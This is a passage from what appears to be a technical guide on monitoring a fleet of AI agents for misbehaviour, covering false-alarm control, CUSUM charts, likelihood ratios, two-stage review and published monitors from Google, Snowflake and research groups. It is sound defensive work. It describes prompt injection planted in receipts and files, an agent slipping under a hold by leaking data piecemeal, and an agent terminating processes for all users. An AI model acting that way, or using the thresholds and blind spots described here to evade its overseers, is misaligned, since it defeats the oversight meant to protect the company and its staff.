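When only a tenth of the peers misbehave, a misbehaving agent's distance from the average already falls from 4.0 to 2.3. When half misbehave, misbehaving and well-behaved agents are equally far from the average. When 90% misbehave, the monitor would be more likely to flag a well-behaved agent than a misbehaving one. Excluding the most unusual quarter of peers would help in the second row but could make the problem worse in the last, where the well-behaved agents are the unusual ones.

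### Keeping a fixed reference

The company can limit this danger by keeping a fixed reference baseline alongside the live one. The reference comes from sessions that reviewers have checked, and it changes only when a person approves the change. An agent that reads 14 records is four standard deviations above a reference average of six, regardless of what its peers are doing.

Using the reference alone would bring back the false alerts that peer comparisons avoid. In the quarter-end rush, for example, all 500 of the expense agents' daily sessions could look unusual. The company can instead compare each session with the live baseline and, once a day, compare the group's average with the reference. A rush would then produce one alert about the group, which a reviewer could resolve quickly by checking the date.

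The daily comparison is sensitive because it uses so many sessions. If two of the 20 agents began reading 14 records, the group's average would rise from 6 to 6.8. With 500 independent sessions, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.09. Real sessions are not fully independent, and harmless changes will also move the average, so the company should set the alert at a rise large enough to matter, perhaps one record, rather than at any detectable change.

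Together, the two baselines help a reviewer decide where to look. If an agent is far from both, the problem probably lies with that agent. If it is close to its peers but they are all far from the reference, the reviewer should look for a shared cause, such as an update, a common document or a seasonal rush. If it is far from its peers but close to the reference, the peers may have changed while the agent did not.

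Like any baseline, a fixed reference cannot reveal misbehaviour that was there from the start, such as an improper shortcut that every copy has taken since its first test run. The company could add sessions of a different model doing the same tasks. That model would be less likely to take the same shortcut, but it would also differ in harmless ways, so the company should respond to a mismatch by reading a few sessions rather than blocking the agents.

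## Setting thresholds across a fleet and over time

Once every agent has a baseline, either its own or borrowed, the company can convert each session's anomaly score into a p-value. At the end of a day it has 10,000 p-values and must decide which sessions its reviewers should read. It tests the same agents again the next day, so it also needs a way to notice an agent whose sessions are each only slightly odd.

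### Three rules for one day's scores

With a fixed cut-off, the monitor raises an alert whenever a p-value is 0.4% or less. With a top-40 rule, reviewers read the 40 sessions with the lowest p-values, however low or high. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of the day's alerts that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this limit as a way to manage review resources.

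The company first chooses α, the share of false alerts it will tolerate. For N sessions, the procedure then has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with k × α / N.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit, and flag the k sessions with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the company tolerates 50%, so the limits for 10,000 sessions are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.00015 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.00008, 0.00009 and 0.00014, the smallest is above its limit, but the third is below 0.00015, so the procedure flags all three.

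The table compares the rules on an ordinary day with one bad session and on a day when a planted instruction in a shared document produces 300 bad sessions. It assumes that 40% of bad sessions have p-values below 0.005%, 80% below 0.4% and 90% below 2.6%.

| Rule (invented fleet) | Ordinary day | Attack day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.4% | 41 alerts, 0.8 of them real | 280 alerts, 240 of them real |
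| Top 40 | 40 alerts, 0.8 of them real | 40 alerts, nearly all real |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 50% | 3 alerts, 0.4 of them real | 520 alerts, 270 of them real |

During the attack, the fixed cut-off produces seven times as many alerts as reviewers can handle, but the surge is a useful warning because chance would hardly ever produce more than 60 alerts in a day. The top-40 rule keeps the workload steady but leaves about 260 bad sessions unread. It also hides the size of the attack until reviewers notice that almost every alert is real. The company could use the top 40 as its reading list, separately count the p-values below 0.4%, and treat a sudden rise in that count as a fleet-wide incident.

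The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is much stricter on the ordinary day and much looser on the attack day, when its cut-off rises to about 2.6%. Many low p-values are evidence that many sessions are bad, so the procedure can flag less extreme sessions and still keep half its alerts real.

On ordinary days, however, only about 14% of its alerts would be real. This is still within the 50% limit, because the false discovery rate averages each day's share of false alerts, and a day without alerts counts as zero. About three ordinary days in ten would have no alerts, while others would have several false ones. A company that wants half of a month's alerts to be real should not expect that from this procedure when bad sessions are rare.

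### Finding one bad session among 10,000

To flag a lone bad session while tolerating 50% false alerts, the procedure needs a p-value of at most:

1 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.00005

The smallest possible p-value with n calibration sessions is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set must contain at least 19,999 sessions to reach 1/20,000. The whole fleet completes that many in two days, but a single agent would need 800 days. If each agent had its own calibration set of 25 sessions, the procedure would typically flag nothing until about 400 sessions in one day were bad.

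If pooled sessions all get their p-values from one calibration set, an unusually quiet set would lower them all at once. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure's guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes the same result. The harmless sessions must be independent of one another and of the calibration set, but the bad sessions may depend on each other, as they would if one planted instruction caused them all.

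A quarter-end rush would violate the independence assumption. If it gave all 500 of the day's expense sessions extremely low p-values, the procedure would flag them all and its cut-off would rise to nearly 5%. It would then also flag about 450 harmless sessions by agents that don't handle expenses.

The company could avoid this by applying the procedure separately to 20 peer groups, each with 500 sessions a day. A lone bad session would then need a p-value of only 0.1% to trigger an alert, which requires 999 calibration sessions, or two days of the group's work. But at a 50% tolerance, the procedure produces about two false alerts on average on a day with nothing wrong, regardless of the group's size. Twenty groups would produce about 40, as many as the fixed cut-off produces.

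This guarantee, like the one for a single p-value, holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested how much the false discovery rate varies between sets, using public data on card payments, with up to 2,000 payments for calibration and a target rate of 20%. The rate averaged 19.1%, but it exceeded 22.8% for a tenth of the calibration sets. Their more cautious p-values lowered the 22.8% figure to 20.2%, but also reduced the share of frauds detected from 68% to 61%.

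These results are encouraging for a fraud team with many cases to find, but one in ten of the test payments was fraudulent, compared with about one in 580 in the full dataset. With 2,000 payments for calibration and another 2,000 to test, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005. Flagging a lone fraud would require a p-value of 0.0001 or less, so the procedure could not have caught one, however unusual it looked. On two of the seven datasets in the study, the procedure found almost none of the anomalies.

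One version of the cautious p-values, which holds for 90% of calibration sets, multiplies the smallest p-value by about 4.6. The company would then need about 92,000 calibration sessions, or nine days of the fleet's work, to flag a lone bad session.

### Deciding before the day is over

*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) points out that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can flag any session. If the company runs the procedure at midnight, a theft at nine in the morning goes unnoticed for 15 hours. The top-40 rule causes the same delay, though reviewers could shorten it by reading the top five sessions every three hours instead.

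Online versions of false discovery control test each session as it finishes, drawing on an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each alert adds some back. The amount used sets the cut-off for that test. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) identifies a serious weakness of this approach when anomalies are rare, which statisticians call alpha-death. During a long quiet period nothing replenishes the budget, so the cut-off shrinks towards zero and the monitor can no longer raise alerts.

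Their remedy is to let the past fade. After each test, the weight of all earlier alerts falls by a factor δ, slightly below 1. This permits a minimum cut-off that does not depend on when the last alert occurred:

minimum cut-off = α × η × (1 − δ)

η is a small constant that prevents division by zero when there have been no recent alerts. With α at 0.5, δ at 0.9999 and η at 1, the minimum is 0.00005. This happens to equal the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for a single bad session, so the company would again need 19,999 calibration sessions.

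In simulations with anomalies as rare as one observation in 10,000, the adapted rules still detected them, while the standard rules' detection rate fell towards zero. But precision fell as anomalies became rarer, and the adapted rules had about the same trade-off between precision and detection rate as a fixed cut-off. Their advantage is that an operator can choose a target precision without labelled examples.

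The rules may miss that target on real data. When Rebjock and colleagues tested them on a public dataset of server measurements, neither the standard nor the adapted rules controlled the ordinary false discovery rate very precisely. They calculated the p-values with a simple normal model that ignored dependence between successive measurements.

The basic proof by Rebjock and colleagues requires the p-value from each harmless session to be independent of all the others. They also give a version in which a p-value may depend on the previous L p-values, and the monitor waits L tests before an alert can loosen its cut-off. If a batch of odd claims affected the expense agents for four hours, L would have to cover the nearly 1,700 sessions the fleet ran in that time. A monitor could also allow for any kind of dependence, but Rebjock and colleagues consider that too strict because the cut-off would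 again shrink to almost nothing.

A monitor can also revise its earlier flags. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (Krönert, Hattab and Celisse, 2024) describes a detector that keeps re-examining recent observations after a shift in normal behaviour, until there is enough new data to judge them with confidence. If an agent is updated in the morning, a session flagged at ten o'clock might drop out of the reviewers' queue by evening. This would suit a queue of sessions to read, but it would be little use for stopping a payment that the agent made at ten.

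### Testing the same agent 350 times

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds low for one session, but each agent runs 350 sessions in its 14 days. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.996^350 = 75%

About 300 of the fleet's 400 agents would therefore set off a false alarm at some point, even if none ever misbehaved. An alert on an agent's record is weak evidence against the agent, and replacing every agent that sets one off would mean replacing most of the fleet early.

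Even if the company waited for repeated alerts, it would still flag many harmless agents. Over 350 sessions, 41% of them would have at least two false alarms and 17% at least three. To keep the chance of any false alarm over an agent's life down to 5%, the company would need a cut-off of about 0.015% per session and a calibration set of more than 6,800.

Counting alerts also discards information, since a p-value of 0.5% is ignored and one of 0.001% counts the same as one of 0.4%. The company could instead combine all of an agent's p-values with Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up their logarithms. But Bates and colleagues showed that this method raises too many false alarms when the p-values share a calibration set. If it combines three times as many p-values as there are calibration sessions, a test set to a 5% false alarm rate actually has a rate of about 20% in large samples.

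### The cumulative sum chart

Factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to detect small, lasting changes in a production line. It keeps a running total S of how far recent measurements exceed the normal level. For each new session, let z be the distance from the baseline average in standard deviations. The new total is:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 makes the total, S, drift downwards while behaviour is normal, though never below zero. A common choice is to raise an alert when S reaches 5.

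Suppose the expense agent, which usually reads six employee records with a standard deviation of two, starts to read a few more.

| Session | Records read | z | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The monitor raises an alert at the eighth session, although no session was more than two standard deviations above average. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, the chart detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about ten sessions on average, while a fixed cut-off of 0.4% would take about 20. The chart would also produce about 11 false alerts a day across the fleet, compared with 40 for the fixed cut-off.

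The chart is worse at catching a single extreme session. Thursday's session with 14 records would add only 3.5 to the total, so it would not trigger an alert by itself. The company therefore needs both the chart and a cut-off for individual sessions. Because the total keeps restarting from zero, a harmless agent that ran for long enough would eventually set off a false alarm.

### A running likelihood ratio

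A running likelihood ratio can limit the chance of a false alarm over an agent's whole life. The ratio starts at 1. After each session, the monitor multiplies it by the probability of what it observed if the agent is misbehaving, divided by the probability of the same observations if the agent is behaving normally.

Suppose a normal expense session has a 10% chance of reading bank details, while an agent following a planted instruction reads them in half its sessions. A session that reads them multiplies the running value by 0.5/0.1, or 5. A session that doesn't read them multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Four sessions in a row that read bank details bring the value to 5^4, or 625, and a fifth brings it to 3,125. If only three out of five sessions read them, the value is about 39.

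If the agent is behaving normally, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, which equals 1 apart from rounding. The running value therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $1,000, the average final amount cannot exceed $1, so at most one gambler in 1,000 can reach $1,000.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) explains that, by Ville's inequality, the running value for an agent that follows the baseline model has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. If the alert threshold is 1,000, the chance of ever raising an alert against such an agent is therefore at most 0.1%. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the bound holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops, so reviewers can check the value as often as they like.

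The company replaces about 29 agents a day, so alerting at 1,000 would produce at most one false alert every 35 days. An agent that read bank details in half its sessions would typically reach 1,000 after about 14 sessions. Alerting at 50 would shorten detection to about eight sessions but produce up to one false alert every two days. Either option would use very little of the review budget.

The limit on false alarms holds even if the company guesses the misbehaviour wrongly. If a misbehaving agent reads bank details in 30% of sessions instead of the assumed 50%, the monitor may take much longer to detect it, but the limit stays the same. The limit can fail if the assumed baseline is too low. If harmless agents read bank details in 20% of sessions instead of the assumed 10%, the chance of a false alarm could rise from 0.1% to about 10%. At 30%, most harmless agents would cross the threshold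 of 1,000 before the company replaced them.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) argues that monitoring against a single learned model is uninformative because the model is almost certainly wrong, so an alarm would be justified from the start. This is a serious problem for agents with short histories, since 25 sessions are too few to be sure of a 10% rate. The paper proposes testing against a set of plausible models and raising an alarm only if the true model lies outside the set.

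The company could treat any rate up to 20% as normal. A session that reads bank details would then multiply the value by 2.5 instead of 5, and the value would take eight such sessions in a row to cross 1,000 instead of five. If only half the sessions read bank details, detection would take about 31 sessions instead of 14. That delay of less than a day seems acceptable in exchange for a limit the company can trust.

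Setting the alert level from past runs also protects against a wrong model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that learns the likelihood ratio from successful and unsuccessful runs by language models. It then records the ratio's highest value in each run of a separate successful set and places the alert level near the top of those values. The guarantee is weaker because an unlucky set of runs can produce a poor level, but detection may improve. For whole agent lives, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would require 999 past lives, or 35 days of replacements. The fleet would also have few bad sessions to learn the ratio from.

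### Misbehaviour that starts late

A running likelihood ratio can be slow to detect misbehaviour after a long record of good behaviour. Each harmless session without bank details lowers the ratio, so after 100 normal sessions it would typically be about 10^−16. If the agent then began misbehaving, the ratio would take about 86 more sessions to reach 1,000, which is more than three days' work.

The CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its total cannot fall below zero. The company could likewise reset the likelihood ratio to 1 whenever it fell below 1, but would then lose the lifetime limit on false alarms.

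Starting a new ratio each morning and running all of them in parallel can keep false alarms within the limit. With 14 ratios over an agent's life, each would need an alert level of 14,000 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 0.1%. An agent that started misbehaving in the morning would then trigger an alert after about 19 sessions, compared with 14 for a single ratio started at the right moment. If the misbehaviour started in the afternoon, the next morning's ratio would catch it with at most about a day's extra delay.

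The same method can work inside a session. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm for tool-using agents that a monitor can check after each retrieval or tool call, before the final answer. If the alarm goes off, the system could stop the agent, send the case to a person or make the agent search again. The limit on false alarms holds as long as the agent's risk stays within an acceptable level chosen in advance. For the expense agent, the monitor could gather evidence over 40 actions instead of several days.

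### How long to wait before acting

Every method that accumulates evidence lets some misbehaviour continue in the meantime. In the example, the agent runs about 14 sessions before the value reaches 1,000, and it reads bank details in about seven of them. *Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent* describes the same dilemma in intrusion response. Responding early causes many false alarms and interrupts legitimate users, but waiting for a more complete picture of the attack may mean responding too late.

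*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) treats this dilemma as a choice of how long to wait after a signal before acting on it, since hackers are rare and most signals are therefore false.

They calculated the optimal waiting time with dynamic programming, which weighs each decision's immediate cost against its effect on later costs. Because the optimal policy is often hard to implement, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, this policy behaved much like the optimal one and performed better than commonly used policies, including m-strike policies, which respond after a fixed number of signals.

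This is consistent with the fleet calculation, in which 17% of harmless agents would collect three strikes. But the comparison comes from simulations, so the company would have to work out a waiting time from its own costs and signal rates. The company would also have much less time to wait with an agent that lasts 14 days than with a human user's account.

The company can adjust the detector as well as the waiting time. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, model the detector's settings and the choice of which alarms to investigate as one decision, because the settings determine how many alarms there are. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) compares retuning the detector over time with varying only the waiting time, and reports that retuning reduces costs significantly. For example, the company could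 lower an agent's alert level from 1,000 to 50 when it gives the agent access to more valuable data.

### Actions that cannot wait

Any wait is too long when a single action can cause irreversible harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database or emails the payroll to a stranger, a monitor that needs five observations will be too late. Such actions need a rule that holds them before they happen.

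Suppose holding a deletion until a person approves it costs $20, and a wrongful deletion would cost $1 million (both figures are invented). Under the cost rule from earlier, the hold is worthwhile if the chance that the deletion is wrongful is above $20 / $1,000,000, or 0.002%. If one deletion in 10,000 is wrongful, that chance is 0.01%, five times the threshold, before the monitor has calculated an anomaly score. The company should therefore hold every deletion, including those in sessions that look entirely normal.

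Holding such actions for approval is practical only if they are rare. If agents requested 500 deletions a day, approvals would overwhelm the reviewers, and the company would do better to make deletions reversible by keeping backups for 30 days. Backups cannot undo a payroll leak, so the company would still have to hold emails that send payroll data outside. An agent could avoid this rule by leaking one employee's details at a time. Each email might then look too minor to hold, and the running ratio would have to catch the pattern.

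## Reviewing alerts and what published agent monitors report

When a monitor holds an email or flags a session, somebody still has to work out whether the agent had a good reason for what it did. A language model can do part of this work by comparing the session with the agent's assignment. The company can therefore use a lightweight statistical check to pick out unusual sessions, then have a language model or a person read only those. Published results on such monitors give some idea of how well this works, though much of the evidence comes from artificial tests.

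### Two-stage review

Suppose the fleet's statistical pass detects 90% of bad sessions and has a false alarm rate of 1%. A language model then reads each flagged session alongside the employee's request. It recognises 90% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Invented fleet, per day | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
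| Flagged by the statistical pass | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by the language model | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |

Multiplying the rates gives a combined detection rate of 81% and a combined false alarm rate of 0.05%. Reviewers would get about six alerts a day, and one in seven would be real. A single monitor that detected 80% of bad sessions at a 0.4% false alarm rate would give them about 41 alerts a day, and one in 50 would be real.

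The statistical pass also saves computing time. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor for groups of agents that work together. Its statistical detector took 0.06 seconds per decision on average, while the fastest detectors based on language models took 8.4 seconds. At 8.4 seconds per session, a language model would need more than 23 hours of computing time to check all 10,000 of the fleet's daily sessions, but about 14 minutes to check the 101 flagged ones.

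Two-stage review is especially useful for agents with short histories because the statistical pass can use a looser threshold. An agent's first 25 sessions are enough to set a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 4%, which would produce 385 false alerts a day if every agent had that much history. If a language model dismissed 95% of those, about 19 would be left for reviewers, well within the budget of 40. The company could then start using each agent's own record on the agent's second day.

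### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 14% figure assumes that the model wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless sessions it reads. But the statistical pass chose those sessions because they looked odd, and whatever made them look odd may mislead the model too. With the subscript 1 for the statistical pass and 2 for the model, the precision is:

precision = (b × d₁ × d₂) / (b × d₁ × d₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂)

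The company has to measure d₂ and f₂ on sessions that the statistical pass has flagged. If it measures them on ordinary sessions, it will probably underestimate f₂.

| Share of harmless flagged sessions that the model also flags | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 14% |
| 20% | 20 | 4% |
| 40% | 40 | 2% |
| 100% | 100 | 0.8% |

Solomon and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens. They added a language model that sorted logs into types of failure or marked them as benign. It recognised 95% of benign logs in one test but reduced the statistical detector's false alarms by only about 60%. The comparison is rough, because the 95% comes from just 100 benign logs and the 60% is an average over several tests. Still, it suggests that harmless sessions that a statistical detector wrongly flags are also harder for a language model to classify. A 60% reduction in the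 invented fleet would leave 40 false alerts a day and a precision of 2%, no better than the single monitor.

Two stages detect more bad sessions when they miss the same ones, because a session reaches reviewers only if both stages catch it. If each stage catches 90% of bad sessions, the combined detection rate is 90% when their misses overlap completely and 80% when they don't overlap at all.

To reduce shared false alarms, the company should give the model evidence that the statistical pass lacks, such as the list of conference trips that could explain the expense agent's 14 record lookups on Thursday.

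However, a model that reads the whole session also reads any instruction planted in a receipt, which could be an instruction to report the session as harmless. As with task labels, the company should at least take the assignment from the employee's original request.

### Google's layered monitor

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, works in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a lightweight pass scans all traffic for statistical anomalies, and a language model examines the unusual sessions. A further layer analyses individual tool calls and their parameters if a case needs closer attention.

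In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to list 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call needs to fail or break an explicit rule. The statistical pass flags the session because the agent made many repetitive calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The service then reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%, an explanation and recommended actions.

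An operator should not assume that 95% of such findings are real. A warehouse manager checking stock might have a good reason to make the same requests. The company could test the probabilities by grouping past findings by stated probability and counting how many its reviewers confirmed in each group. Help Net Security gives no detection or false alarm rates for the service.

Setup could also be awkward for a fleet with high turnover. Google's service can enrol an agent only once it is producing logs, and it does not analyse those logs until somebody enables analysis for that agent. If each replacement counted as a new agent, the company would have to do this for about 29 agents a day, so it would need to automate the step.

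Google is also working on letting users describe their own detectors in ordinary language and test them on past traffic. A company running an expense agent could ask for an alert whenever the agent reads the bank details of someone with no claim in the batch. This detector would need the list of claims but no history of the agent.

### What Snowflake found in real sessions

Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has tested detectors on its own staff's use of agents. In October 2026 it published a review of 610 sessions that one detector had flagged.

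| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Reviewers therefore read about 29 sessions for each confirmed case. If all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be 8%. Even if the sessions were independent, the true confirmed share could be anywhere from about 2% to 5% because of sampling error alone.

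The review covered only flagged sessions, so the number of bad sessions the detector missed, and therefore its detection rate, is unknown. The false alarm rate is also unknown without the total number of sessions from which the 610 came. The detector flagged about 6% of harmless sessions if that total was 10,000, but only about 0.06% if it was a million. The confirmed share would be 3.4% in both cases. Snowflake also cautions that the results do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and reviewers used conservative criteria.

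Most of the false alerts came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context, which is another reason to be wary of a stated probability of 95%. Some of the confirmed cases were attempts that had already been blocked, so reviewing those would avert less harm.

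Snowflake also records a failure when the model returns an error or an unreadable answer, instead of treating the session as harmless. If the invented fleet's language model failed on 10% of flagged sessions and the software treated those sessions as harmless, overall detection would fall from 81% to 73% without anyone noticing.

In another October post, Snowflake described a two-stage detector called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. A small language model screens every session, and a more capable one reassesses the flagged sessions using information such as the user's role and authorised tasks. Since neither stage depends on a statistical baseline, the detector could work from an agent's first session.

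Snowflake tested the detector for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job includes attacking the company's own systems. The detector initially found risky activity by every user, but raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. This suggests that context can remove many false alerts. It does not show that the detector would catch a tester who went beyond the authorised work, because a detector that ignored all testers would also raise no alerts.

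In a separate trial on about 12,000 sessions by engineers, the detector flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network scanning.

One real case in three is far higher than 3.4%, but this trial counted people instead of sessions, and with only three cases the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The single confirmed incident in 12,000 sessions is close to the invented fleet's base rate of one in 10,000, but a count of one is compatible with rates from about one in 2,000 to one in 470,000, even if the detector missed nothing.

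Snowflake looked for missed cases by having three language models review every session, including those the detector had cleared. People then examined the cases on which the models disagreed, but the post gives no results. This check could miss a bad session if all three models made the same mistake. People checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would have some chance of finding it.

Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which is fewer than 36 sessions. That workload is similar to the fleet's review budget. But if one session in 10,000 were bad, 36 flags would contain at most 1.8 bad sessions on average, a precision of at most 5%. Independent tests would be useful because Snowflake plans to offer the detector to its customers.

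### How much history research monitors need

Research monitors differ widely in how much normal behaviour they need to observe. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) presents AMDM, which tracks measures of an agent's performance, robustness, safety, cost and effect on users. By default, AMDM compares each measure with its average over the last 80 observations. It then combines the measures using the same kind of distance as IDES.

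An agent in the fleet would produce 80 observations in two sessions if the company recorded one per action, or in just over three days if it recorded one per session. Either wait is short, but the baseline keeps moving, so an agent that misbehaves steadily will soon look normal.

TraceAegis, the monitor that Liu and colleagues tested on hospital and purchasing agents, needs more data. It splits normal runs into short sequences of tool calls and uses a language model to summarise when each sequence is appropriate. For example, it might learn from separate runs that both knee pain and arm pain can lead to a referral to orthopaedics. It flags a new run that contains an unfamiliar sequence or does not meet the conditions for a familiar one.

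The published results imply that about 1,000 normal runs per agent were available for learning. No single agent in the invented fleet completes that many, but the 20 expense agents together do in two days. TraceAegis also keeps every relationship between tools that it learns, so after an agent update it would still accept sequences that only the old version used, unless the company rebuilt the baseline.

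Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs for each application. They trained a neural network to compress the logs of these runs and reconstruct them. The network reconstructs unfamiliar behaviour less accurately, so its reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. The 20 expense agents would need four days to produce 2,000 sessions, while a single agent would need 80 days.

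They also tested the effect of changing an application after training. For a group of travel-planning agents, rewording one agent's description raised the false alarm rate from 25% to 27%. Adding a weather tool raised it to 89%. These results come from only one application, but they support keeping much of an agent's history after a small change in wording and restarting the affected parts after adding a tool. Retraining took only about an hour on an ordinary processor, but collecting new normal runs would take longer.

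*TrajAD* avoids this delay by training a language model on many kinds of task before it monitors a particular agent. The training and test data comprised 63,484 runs, half of them normal. A version trained without any physical tasks, such as cleaning, achieved an F1 score of 83.1% on those tasks, compared with 83.8% for a version whose training included them.

That is encouraging for new agents, although the model became worse at identifying the exact step that went wrong. The result may also be too optimistic, because the same editing process produced the anomalies in every type of task and the model may have partly learned to detect the editing.

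### Artificial anomalies and false alarm rates

All four projects created most or all of their test anomalies deliberately. Shukla simulated measurement streams and inserted events such as sudden jumps in cost. Liu and colleagues gave agents improper tasks, planted malicious instructions in tool responses and changed correct referrals, for instance by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Solomon and colleagues used misleading prompts, malicious web pages, a poisoned database and tasks likely to produce biased or invented answers. *TrajAD* inserted faulty reasoning, wrong tool calls and pointless loops into good runs. Some of these anomalies, such as cleaning the same object twice, would not need human intervention.

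Liu and colleagues describe one of the more realistic tests, which took place inside a technology company. Testers hid an attack in a configuration file that an agent read while searching for software vulnerabilities. The attack caused the agent to write its report before checking its findings on running software. The monitor, TraceAegis, caught 132 of 140 altered sequences of tool calls, but Liu and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this test. Shukla also used 8,400 events from a working office assistant, labelled by two people, but gives no separate error rates for these events.

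The table applies the published error rates to the invented fleet as if each rate applied to whole sessions. The rates for TraceAegis are estimates, because Liu and colleagues report precision, detection and accuracy but not false alarm rates. Their figures closely fit a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alerts a day in the fleet | Precision at one bad session in 10,000 |
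|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla's AMDM, all anomaly types | 95% | 7.5% | 750 | 0.13% |
| Liu and colleagues' TraceAegis, lowest false alarm rate | 86% | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| TraceAegis, highest false alarm rate | 93% | 36% | 3,600 | 0.03% |
| Solomon and colleagues' LumiMAS, average | 77% | 27% | 2,670 | 0.03% |
| *TrajAD* | 82% | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |

The two rows for TraceAegis use different language models and different tasks. *TrajAD* reports a precision of 83% on balanced data, but it is unclear how this figure was averaged, so it does not give a reliable false alarm rate.

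Shukla also reports a much lower false alarm rate of 0.9% for AMDM, but only for simulated agents that drifted from their goals. Even if AMDM had that false alarm rate in the fleet and caught every bad session, its precision would be about 1.1%.

The monitors could reach lower false alarm rates than these figures. Solomon and colleagues chose their threshold to maximise the F1 score on a set in which half the runs were bad. False alarms lower precision only a little in such a set, so the threshold that maximises F1 is much lower than it would be in the fleet. The company could raise the threshold, but would then catch fewer bad sessions.

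LumiMAS's test sets, with only 100 harmless runs each, are also too small to show whether a higher threshold could bring the false alarm rate down to 0.4%. Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 3%.

The 90% detection and 1% false alarm rates assumed for the statistical pass in the worked example are therefore optimistic. Only the better TraceAegis result comes close to them, and TraceAegis already relies on a language model.

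### Matching the response to the evidence

Automatically stopping every flagged session would interrupt about 27 authorised jobs for each confirmed case, at the precision Snowflake measured. The company needs milder responses when the evidence is weaker, as card issuers do when they ask a customer to confirm a payment. It can log the session, ask for approval, restrict the agent or stop it.

The company can choose between these responses with the cost rule, using the same $5,000 loss as before. A stronger response is worthwhile when the extra loss it prevents exceeds its extra cost. For example, suppose restricting an agent costs $28 more than asking for approval and prevents a further 30% of the loss. Restricting the agent is the better choice if p × 30% × $5,000 > $28, that is, when p is above about 1.9%.

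| Response (invented figures) | Cost per alert | Share of loss averted | Best when the chance of a bad session is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the session | $0 | 0% | Below 0.08% |
| Ask an employee to approve payments and deletions | $2 | 50% | 0.08% to 1.9% |
| Restrict the agent to reading | $30 | 80% | 1.9% to 23% |
| Stop the agent | $200 | 95% | Above 23% |

In the two-stage example, a session flagged only by the statistical pass has about a 0.9% chance of being bad, so the company should ask for approval while the language model reads it. If the model flags it too, the chance rises to 14% and the company should restrict the agent, then stop it if a reviewer confirms the problem. But if the two stages share so many errors that a session flagged by both has only a 2% chance of being bad, even restricting the agent is barely worthwhile.

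A restriction should remove the abilities that make the agent dangerous. Snowflake cites Meta's Agents Rule of Two, under which the riskiest agents combine untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The expense agent has all three, because it reads receipts from outside, sees bank details and issues payments. Blocking its payments and outgoing messages would remove the third but let it keep reading claims.

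The company can also limit how fast an agent makes tool calls, which Help Net Security lists among the recommended responses to Google's catalogue example. If the catalogue held 50,000 items, the agent would need 500 calls to copy it. A limit of 50 calls an hour would make the copying take ten hours, which gives a reviewer time to intervene. A rate limit would not stop an agent from sending the whole payroll in a single email.

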